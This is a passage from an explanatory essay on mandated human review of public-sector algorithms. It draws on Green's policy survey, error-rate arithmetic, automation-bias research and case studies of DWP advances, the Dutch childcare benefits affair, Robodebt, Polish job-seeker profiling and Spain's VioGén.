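# Human review of automated decisions: whether it corrects errors or only lends them legitimacy

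## What the rules require and the two charges against them

Many laws require human review of serious decisions about people that involve software. An agency may let an algorithm score a benefit claim, a defendant or a family, provided that a person looks at the result and has the power to change it. Critics say that the reviewer seldom corrects the software's mistakes, and that the reviewer's presence makes bad systems look acceptable.

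The screening of a British welfare payment is an ordinary example of this arrangement. People who claim Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's assessment of the system's fairness, explains how the department screens requests for fraud. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the estimate is low and no other fraud check flags the request, DWP normally pays the same day without involving an official. If the estimate is high, a DWP employee looks at the available evidence and approves or declines the request.

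The model's estimate is a risk score. The employee is the reviewer, and the employee's work is human oversight, in which a person judges a particular algorithmic output and can change or stop it. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation (here, paying a request that the model flagged), and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. An oversight mandate is a law, court ruling or official policy that requires human oversight. Some researchers use "human oversight" more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes developers who watch a system's accuracy drift over time and compliance officers who can order its retraining. The dispute over mandates is mostly about the narrow sense, in which one person reviews one output.

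DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard", and it has designed part of the step with care. The employee does not see the risk score or know that the model sent the case, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group. But DWP's official record of the tool, published in December 2025, lists the required training as "N/A". DWP also uses the employee's decision to measure the model's accuracy. It counts a referral as correct when the employee declines the request, so a wrong refusal would count as a success for the model. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a request referred, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. Reviewers may have been correcting a model that refers too many older claimants, and DWP decided to retrain it. The assessment gives ratios between groups but no override rate, so outsiders cannot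 tell how often reviewers correct the model.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that mandate or advise human oversight in the public sector. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed the academic literature and the news, and looked up what vendors, agencies and courts had written about two contested American tools: the risk scores that criminal courts use, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child neglect. He found 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the two tools, and sorted them all by their central principle.

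Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and other jurisdictions, including Kenya and Québec, have passed or proposed similar rules. Some forbid such decisions by default, while others allow them but give the person affected certain rights, most often the right to request human review afterwards.

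Another fourteen documents stress discretion, an official's freedom to decide a case on its circumstances within the law. One is Canada's directive on automated decisions, which requires a human to make the final decision when the impact is high. However, ten of the fourteen are the documents about the two American tools, so this group consists largely of what agencies, vendors and courts said about tools that were already under attack.

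The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters saw that an agency could satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them. One is the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, whose Article 14 covers effective oversight. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven, but he identified some common elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's output.

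Green gathered the documents by search and took a quarter of them from two American controversies, so his sample can't show how common each approach is worldwide. His more telling observation is that policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. When they do cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

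### Two separate charges

Green's first charge is that reviewers cannot do the job. A nominal human is enough to escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions. Reviewers with real discretion, he argues, are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, because they discard accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice. Asking for "meaningful" review does not fix this, since explanations can raise people's trust in an output even when it is wrong, and training reduces over-reliance without ending it. Green says the "vast majority" of research points this way. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a milder account of the literature, describing "mixed results". It reports that training and showing confidence scores have inconsistent benefits, and that accuracy improves on certain tasks where the person has to choose from options the system proposes.

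The second charge is that human review provides legitimation, meaning it makes a system seem acceptable to courts, officials or the public whether or not it is. Green argues that an oversight mandate gives policymakers a false sense of security about adopting a flawed algorithm. It also shifts the blame for harm from the agency heads and vendors who chose the system to the front-line employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

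Green presents legitimation as a consequence of the reviewers' failure, but either charge could be true without the other, and he supplies half of the argument for that himself. Excellent reviewers would stop a facial recognition system from naming the wrong person, but the system would still extend police surveillance, which is what many of its opponents object to, and good review would make it harder to argue against. Conversely, reviewers might miss nearly every error in an agency where nobody mentions them when defending the system. Testing the first charge requires comparing error rates with and without review, while testing the second requires examining how courts, agencies and the public use the fact that a reviewer exists.

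DWP has used that fact to defend the advances model. A spokesperson said "Real people always make the final call", Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The remark has the form Green describes. It is not evidence that these people decide badly, and if they decide well, it is a fair point in the model's favour.

Regulators have since raised both worries. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. Green would require agencies to justify a system with evidence and win public approval for it before using it.

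### The arithmetic of a review step

Human review can do harm as well as good, because a reviewer who can correct a wrong output can also overturn a right one.

Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review then removes *e·d* errors and adds *(1−e)·f* new ones, so it lowers the error rate only if

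*e·d > (1−e)·f*

In 1,000 cases with *e* = 10%, *d* = 40% and *f* = 5%, the algorithm gets 100 wrong and the reviewer corrects 40 of them. The reviewer leaves 95% of the 900 correct outputs alone but makes the other 45 wrong, so errors rise from 100 to 105 and the error rate from 10% to 10.5%. To break even, *d/f* would have to equal *(1−e)/e*, which is 9, but it is only 8.

The better the algorithm, the harder this test becomes. The same reviewer, placed behind three different algorithms, has these effects:

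| Algorithm's error rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Error rate after review | Break-even *d/f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 49 |
| 10% | 4% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 9 |
| 30% | 12% | 3.5% | 21.5% | 2.3 |

Where an agency puts the reviewer therefore matters a lot. Fraud is rare among benefit claims, so even a good model may flag many honest people, and the error rate can be far higher among flagged requests than among all requests. DWP puts review in the more favourable place by sending its reviewers mainly flagged requests.

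Equivalently, when each case has two possible outcomes, review lowers the error rate if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, only 40 of the 85 overrides are right, so review raises the error rate. The override rate alone can't be used to tell whether review reduces errors. It is 8.5% here, and it would also be 8.5% if the reviewer corrected 85 of the 100 errors and introduced none.

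Errors differ in what they cost, of course. If a missed error costs *H* and a wrong override costs *C*, review pays when

*e·d·H > (1−e)·f·C + the cost of reviewing*

with the last term counted per case. Suppose (the sums are invented) that refusing an honest claimant does £500 of harm, paying a fraudulent one loses £100, and each review costs £5. For the 1,000 cases above, all of them requests that the algorithm would refuse, the reviewer prevents £20,000 of harm and causes £4,500 of losses, at a cost of £5,000. Review is well worth having, even though it increases the number of errors. With the two harms swapped, it would be a clear waste. So a finding that reviewers raise the error rate does not settle whether a mandate is justified until someone has said which errors matter more. The arithmetic also assumes that each case has a right answer, which is plausible for fraud and much less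 so for a prison sentence.

Researchers treat *d* and *f* as the two sides of a signal detection problem, like a radar operator's task of telling aircraft from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this framework to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. The framework treats reviewers' ability to tell bad outputs from good ones separately from their readiness to object. Telling reviewers to override more often will usually raise both *d* and *f*. To raise *d* alone, reviewers have to get better at telling bad outputs from good ones. Gaube and colleagues explain that this requires the relevant cues to be available and reviewers to notice them and read them correctly.

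### Why checking can be harder than deciding

One reason to expect a low *d* is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine with too little checking. It causes errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If these results are treated roughly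 as values for *f* and *d*, with *e* at 30%, inexperienced readers would raise the error rate from 30% to about 38%, while very experienced readers would lower it only slightly, to about 29%. The experimenters simulated the system and chose its error rate, so these numbers do not carry over to a clinic.

Reviewers who have doubts may also have reasons not to act on them. The EDPS notes that an operator may hesitate to override the system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

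The deeper difficulty predates machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to handle whatever they could not automate. The operator's skills fade from lack of practice, even though taking over in an emergency requires more skill than usual. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

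Bainbridge's strongest point is that if a computer makes the decision because human judgment is not good enough, the human has no standard by which to judge the computer. She called this "an impossible task". If people must check the details, she argued, the computer must use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Green applies this argument to government, where agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to check the predictions, although judging a prediction is harder than making one.

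Not all of this applies to office work. A benefits official handles one file at a time rather than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit matters less there than the loss of skill. The "impossible task" is impossible only if the reviewer has only the information the computer has already used, and uses it less well. An official who can telephone the claimant, or read a letter that never entered the database, has an independent basis for judging the decision. The agency decides whether reviewers get that information and the time to use it.

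## Dutch student grants and childcare benefits: how discretion moved from caseworkers to software

In the past, officials could usually telephone a claimant and weigh the answer. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. They have too little time and too many cases that the rules don't quite fit, so they develop routines for coping. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy that citizens actually experience. He thought the work needed "human judgment that cannot be programmed".

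A requirement for human oversight assumes that caseworkers are still there to review decisions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) showed how two large Dutch operations had largely stopped using them.

### Student grants and speeding fines

Before the mid-1960s, officials at the State Student Grants Department decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew most of the applicants, and sometimes called a student or a dean to ask how the student's work was going. If a shopkeeper kept no proper accounts, they estimated the family's income. Their superiors had to sign the decisions, but there was still room for considerable prejudice. Officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student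 could afford to pay for university.

The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the step before. Printed letters required a fixed list of possible decisions, which in turn required a fixed set of questions. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and the official accepted or rejected it. The official was still formally responsible, but according to Bovens and Zouridis merely pressed a button to accept. Ben Wagner later called this kind of arrangement quasi-automation, an automated process in which a person only rubber-stamps the result.

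In 1986, a new law specified the assessment in such detail that the agency no longer needed the button. Clerks typed in the students' forms, and the computer worked out the decision and printed it. An official looked at an application only if the student filed a formal objection. From about 1996, the agency began to do without the clerks too, by having students enter their own data and taking incomes from the tax authority's records.

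Speeding fines changed much faster. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or write a ticket. If the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor looked at the circumstances and could lower the fine or drop the case. A judge could then consider the case afresh. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central collection agency around a computer system. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and the agency's computer issues a fixed fine. Nobody assesses the case unless the driver appeals to the prosecutor. Even then, the prosecutor can do less than before. A driver who proved that a road sign was missing could once get the fine reduced, but the new law did not allow such reductions.

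| Stage | Student grants | Speeding fines | What is left for officials to decide | Who holds the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level bureaucracy | Until the mid-1960s | Until 1990 | Whether to pay or punish, and how much | Caseworkers, police, prosecutors |
| Screen-level bureaucracy | Gradually from the mid-1960s | From 1990 | Whether to accept the computer's proposal; later, only objections | Increasingly, the people who write the rules into software |
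| System-level bureaucracy | Emerging from about 1996 | Emerging by 2002 | Objections and complaints | System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts |

The change did a lot of good. Whether an applicant came by car no longer affects the decision, and two students with the same income and circumstances now get the same grant. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested in a footnote that screen-level bureaucracy might be the "third-best option", behind street-level and system-level bureaucracy. If they are right, decisions are worst when a person and software share them, which is roughly the arrangement many oversight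 mandates require.

### The designers' discretion

In a system-level bureaucracy, an agency whose decisions are fixed in software, the designers decide what a vague word in a statute means for everybody. The Dutch student finance system contained one such interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court rejected. A designer's misreading harms everyone the rule covers, not just one caseworker's applicants. A reviewer who works from the same interpretation will not find the mistake, however carefully they check a single file.

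Bovens and Zouridis also worried about rigidity. A rule that software applies without exception can be arbitrary in a new way, because it ignores facts that ought to matter in a particular case. They proposed several safeguards:

- Parliament would examine how an agency intended to turn a new law into software before the law took effect, and an audit office or a separate supervisor would inspect the systems afterwards. (Amsterdam later tried a form of prior review on Smart Check, its welfare fraud model.)
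- Hardship clauses would let citizens raise circumstances that the software could not take into account, and a charter could guarantee that a staff member would assess their situation on request.
- Panels of citizens would help the agency find where its rules produced unjust results.
- The agency would publish its electronic forms and decision trees, so that people could check them and challenge them in court.

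Human review of individual cases is only a small part of this list. The two authors accepted that large welfare states could no longer account for each individual decision, and focused mostly on making the designers answerable.

Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that the systems had spread and become linked. In 2014, computers made 77% of the decisions on child benefit (a general payment to parents, separate from the childcare benefit discussed below). They also decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. When a municipality registers a birth, the child benefit agency prepares a claim from that record, and the agency's decision starts an application for a further supplement. A mistake at one step can carry over to the next, and some systems could not delete a wrong decision, so staff could only attach a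 note saying that it was inaccurate.

The revision also changed the description of who holds discretion. In 2002 the important figures were the designers of large, planned systems. By 2020 small teams of software engineers were proposing piecemeal changes and new links between databases, and data analysts were looking for patterns that might indicate fraud. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve their proposals, but Zouridis and colleagues thought political control of IT was quite limited in practice. Officials increasingly handled only the cases that the system had rejected or flagged, so the software also determined which citizens got a human decision.

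These claims are about "decision factories", agencies that process huge numbers of similar cases under detailed rules. The evidence from other kinds of work is weaker. In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, 82 of whom used software that turned their observations into a verdict, which they could depart from only with a supervisor's permission. These 82 reported slightly less discretion than their colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also enforced the law in a somewhat more rule-bound way, which their lower perceived discretion did not explain. A single survey can't show that the software caused either difference.

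### How the childcare benefits model worked

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best-known example of officials handling cases that a system had flagged. The state refunds part of parents' childcare costs, from about a third for high earners to up to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and settles the amount later, so parents can end up owing money. The tax authority's benefits office runs the scheme. From 2011 politicians pressed the office to concentrate on fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

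From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a risk model to choose which new applications and changes its staff should check. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance, describes the procedure. Staff trained the model on applications that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. The model looked for features that separated the two groups, such as income, the number of children, or a long distance between home and nursery. Each month it gave every pending decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90% scored below 0.2. The office sent its staff the highest-scoring decisions, and only as many as they had time to check.

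One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. People who had both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

The reviewers knew neither the score nor why an application had reached them. They checked it against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats this lack of information as part of what made the model a black box. That criticism is only partly fair, because hiding the score, as DWP also does, protects against automation bias. But reviewers who don't know why an application was selected can't object to a bad reason. A Dutch official might have cleared a parent without learning that nationality had contributed to her selection.

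Selection itself also did harm, because the office held back the payment until staff had finished their review. Amnesty International reports that selection led immediately to the suspension of benefits. The state secretary gives a narrower account, in which new applicants waited, sometimes for several months, while existing recipients kept their current payments and waited only for the increase they had requested. On either account, selection could leave a family short of money even if its application was correct, and a reviewer's later approval could not undo the delay.

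The reviewers' decisions then went back into the model as new examples. The state secretary wrote that the influence of nationality shrank over the years because the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The office removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018. So human checks did help to correct the model, though it took more than five years, and some of those checks were on applications the office had picked at random. But staff could also wrongly reduce a benefit if a parent failed to send a document or the office failed to record it properly. Such a case would presumably have gone back into the model as an incorrect application and made it more likely to flag similar parents.

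### What the inquiries found

In 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this was wrong or incomplete. In its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the data protection authority found three practices unlawful: keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationality, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to search for organised fraud. It also judged the last two discriminatory.

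Staff were more directly involved in the search for organised fraud than in the model's use. According to Amnesty International, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Officials searched the database for these people themselves, and some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Here officials still had the discretion that Lipsky described, and they used it to discriminate.

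Other inquiries looked beyond the use of data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised a disproportionately harsh approach, and that a government advisory committee later concluded that the benefits office had deliberately gone beyond the limits of enforcement. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented and held parliament and the administrative courts responsible too. The cabinet resigned a month later. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims.

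### How much of the harm came from the model

The model influenced who came under scrutiny. Single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among its thousand highest scores. The state secretary attributed part of this to the design of the benefit, which pays most to people on low incomes, but she could not rule out bias. The office did not formally adopt its assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021, eight months after it had permanently stopped using the model.

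The law and the office's own policies did more to determine what happened to parents after that. The office could reclaim the whole benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs. If staff had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. This was a crude threshold that used no machine learning, and Amnesty International found that nobody verified individual cases. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

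If the office had picked applications by lottery, it would have spread its attention more fairly, but parents who had made a small mistake would still have faced ruinous demands. If it had kept the model but recovered only what each parent had been overpaid, selection would still have been discriminatory and some families would still have waited months for their money, but far fewer would have lost their homes. The law and the way the office enforced it therefore seem to have caused most of the financial damage, while the model and the officials' searches by nationality directed that damage at particular groups. Amnesty International likewise calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal.

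The Dutch case bears on the charge that reviewers can't do the job, because these reviewers had the power to clear an application and didn't see the score that might have swayed them. A reviewer who penalized a parent for a missing signature was applying the strict rule correctly. Training reviewers to spot the model's errors better would not have helped that parent. She needed a reviewer who could decide that the penalty was disproportionate. The hardship clause that Bovens and Zouridis had proposed in 2002 was meant to allow such decisions.

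### Robodebt: taking the reviewer away

Centrelink, which pays Australia's welfare benefits, had long compared the income recipients declared each fortnight with the annual figures employers gave the tax office. If the two disagreed, a compliance officer could examine the file and ask for pay records. The scheme later known as Robodebt, which the government announced in 2015 and moved online in 2016, removed the officer from most cases. Recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't respond or couldn't find the evidence, the software spread their annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

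The method was wrong for anyone with an uneven income, because the benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, and so would seem to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

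The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel". Its finding that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm gives defenders of human review strong evidence. The old compliance officers could catch errors without being expert judges of algorithms, because they could get payslips that the software didn't have and the calculation they were checking was often wrong. Staff also noticed the problem, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the department's leadership about the errors in 2017.

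The comparison is imperfect because the government also greatly increased the number of people it pursued. Human approval would not have made the averaging lawful. Centrelink's officers had sometimes averaged incomes themselves before the scheme began, although on a much smaller scale.

Human review survived at one stage, the appeal, and it worked there. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department did not challenge those rulings in court, and it kept using averages against other people until November 2019. The tribunal's members had found the flaw in the whole scheme, but they could correct only the case in front of them. The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision. It also recommended that agencies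 open their algorithms to independent experts and that a public body audit them, much as Bovens and Zouridis had suggested two decades earlier.

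## Job-seeker profiling in Poland and police risk scores in Spain: reviewers who rarely disagree

Unlike Australia, which removed the reviewer from most cases, Poland and Spain kept one. Reviewers accepted the software's proposal in about 99% of cases in Polish job centres and 95% in Spanish police stations. These rates suggest rubber-stamping, but a very accurate tool could also produce them, so telling the two apart requires evidence about how the reviewers worked.

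### Wagner's seven criteria

Wagner (2019) worried in *Liable, but Not in Control?* that processes in which a person only rubber-stamps the result, which he calls quasi-automation, often escape the special rules for automated decisions.

Wagner gave three examples. The driver of a partly self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow for many emergencies. European border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. He thought officers were very unlikely to ignore a passenger whom an algorithm had picked out from airline booking records, partly because police forces use these searches to test the algorithm. His evidence for this was mostly conversations with people who knew the field. Facebook's outsourced content moderators had a few seconds for each post.

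Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

1. Time: how long the reviewer has for the task.
2. Qualification: whether the reviewer has the skills for it.
3. Liability: how much legal blame the reviewer bears if the system fails. Heavy liability is a warning sign, because the organisation may have put the reviewer there to absorb it.
4. Support: whether the reviewer gets help, including psychological help, with work that is disturbing or needs intense concentration.
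5. Adaptation: how far the reviewer has to adapt to the system, when it should serve the reviewer.
6. Access to information: whether the reviewer can see everything relevant to the decision.
7. Agency: whether the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and does so "on a regular basis".

Wagner took the wording about authority from European data protection regulators, who use it to judge whether human involvement is meaningful under the GDPR. Most of the criteria are matters of degree, and he doesn't say how to weigh them against each other. An inspector could check most of them by looking at how reviewers work. Agency also depends on what reviewers decide, and Wagner considers it "highly likely" that a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the system has too little of it.

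### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland introduced a profiling system in its job centres, which operate in almost 350 towns and cities. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote a 2015 report on the system for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, explains how it worked. The software used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. A clerk collected the rest in an interview. The questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to pick each answer from a list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. Each entry earned 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), and the total determined the person's profile.

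| Profile | Who was in it | Share of the unemployed | Help on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active, well-qualified people likely to find work fairly soon | 2–5% | Little attention, but possibly training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who lacked some skills or education but seemed promising | About two-thirds | The most resources and a wide range of programmes |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction | About 30% | Very little in practice |

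The profile was meant to be advice, and the software let the clerk accept or refuse it. But the labour ministry also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standardised way, which gave clerks a reason not to refuse. Early statistics showed that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. They did so rarely mainly because they had no time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision, and that risk was presumably lower if they had accepted the computer's result.

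By Wagner's criteria, this looks like quasi-automation. Clerks had little time, felt exposed if they disagreed, had to fit people's lives into preset answers and hardly ever used their authority. Access to information was less of a problem, because clerks had just interviewed the person. This gave them the kind of independent knowledge that the operator in Bainbridge's "impossible task" lacks, but they still rarely used it.

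The override rate may still understate how much judgment clerks exercised. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others the profile was one part of a broader assessment. Niklas reports that clerks sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. If they did this by choosing different answers during the interview, the software would have produced the profile they wanted and no override would have appeared in the statistics.

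A wrong profile could keep someone out of most labour market programmes. The system formally excluded about a third of the unemployed from them, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study by Polish sociologists. The profiling law gave the unemployed no right to challenge the computer's decision or to demand that a person reconsider it, so the clerk's initial review was the main human check they could expect.

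There were also signs that the profiles were often poor. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. These findings don't measure how often the profiles were wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a meta-analysis of the algorithm, note that outsiders often can't tell whether a model like this rests on reliable data, because access is restricted.

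Panoptykon used freedom of information law, and in one dispute a court case, to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against it in 2018. Its objection was mostly a formal one, that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool could use instead of leaving this to the government. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. Campaigners, auditors and judges brought the system down for reasons that had little to do with whether clerks were checking its results.

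### How VioGén scores a woman's risk

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. After a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire about signs of danger, such as weapons, death threats and extreme jealousy. The 2019 version had 35 indicators, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The software adds up the weights of the indicators present and converts the total into a risk level. Until 2025 there were five levels: negligible ("no apreciado"), low, medium, high and extreme.

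The risk level determines how police protect the woman. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her occasionally, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. At the extreme level, police protect her around the clock. Officers reassess extreme risk within 72 hours and low risk every 60 days.

The designers chose the cut-offs between levels partly to avoid missing dangerous cases and partly to match the resources available for protection. A low rating therefore reflects police resources as well as the man's assessed risk. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the negligible or low level and under 1% were high or extreme.

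Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, says officers could raise the score but not lower it, and left it unchanged 95% of the time. It concludes that they were delegating the decision to the system. The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, which predates the 2019 questionnaire. Spanish officials gave the same figure in 2024 to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). It's unclear whether the officials had newer data.

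The psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, who has led the work on VioGén since soon after it began, sees the 95% differently. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgments. He has an interest in defending the system, and he declined to give AlgorithmWatch its exact formula. The ministry never granted Eticas's request for the original data, so Eticas worked from public records of homicides and from interviews. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén, but they may not be typical, because Eticas carried out the audit with a foundation for survivors.

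The Star reports that current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women (56%) had negligible or low scores. If the 2021 distribution is roughly typical, 87% of all cases had such scores, so the risk per case would have been about five times as high at the upper levels. This estimate is rough because the killings happened in different years and protection probably prevented some others. It suggests that higher scores do correspond to more dangerous cases, but that many future victims are among the women who get the least protection.

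An officer who overrides the score can also make things worse. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 judgment in which Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, found against the interior ministry for protecting a woman inadequately. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded it as negligible without making further inquiries. This override would count as a sign of agency on Wagner's list, but a raise-only rule would have forbidden it. Under such a rule, a mistaken override wastes police time and endangers someone only if it draws officers away from a woman who needs them more.

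### The changes of 2025 and 2026

A new protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect at the end of June 2025. It abolished the negligible level because some women rated at that level were later attacked, some seriously. Such cases are now rated at least low risk. The protocol says that the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, and that the system doesn't use machine learning. It also tells officers to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and to mark as few indicators as possible "unknown". These instructions may do more good than telling officers to review the score more carefully, since the score depends on what they enter.

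La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reported that a 33-year-old woman whose risk level was low was murdered in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, in January 2026. The same week, El País's *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reported officials' plans to add indicators, including digital violence, assaults during pregnancy, threats to kill children and attempted strangulation. López Ossorio called strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence in cases where there has already been physical violence. Until the questionnaire gives it proper weight, an officer who learns of an attempted strangulation has a good reason to raise the score manually.

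A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche is checking how well the existing indicators predict violence and whether AI techniques would improve on them. Its director told El Español that the ministry had set one "red line", which is that an algorithm cannot decide alone (*VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026). By September 2026 there were 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*, 2026). In December the revised risk assessment was still unfinished, and the caretaker government would leave its launch to the next government, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026).

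### What an override rate can prove

A low override rate does put a ceiling on how many errors reviewers can be correcting. With *e* as the algorithm's error rate and *d* as the share of errors that reviewers put right, corrections make up *e·d* of all cases. They cannot exceed the override rate *r*, so

*d ≤ r/e*

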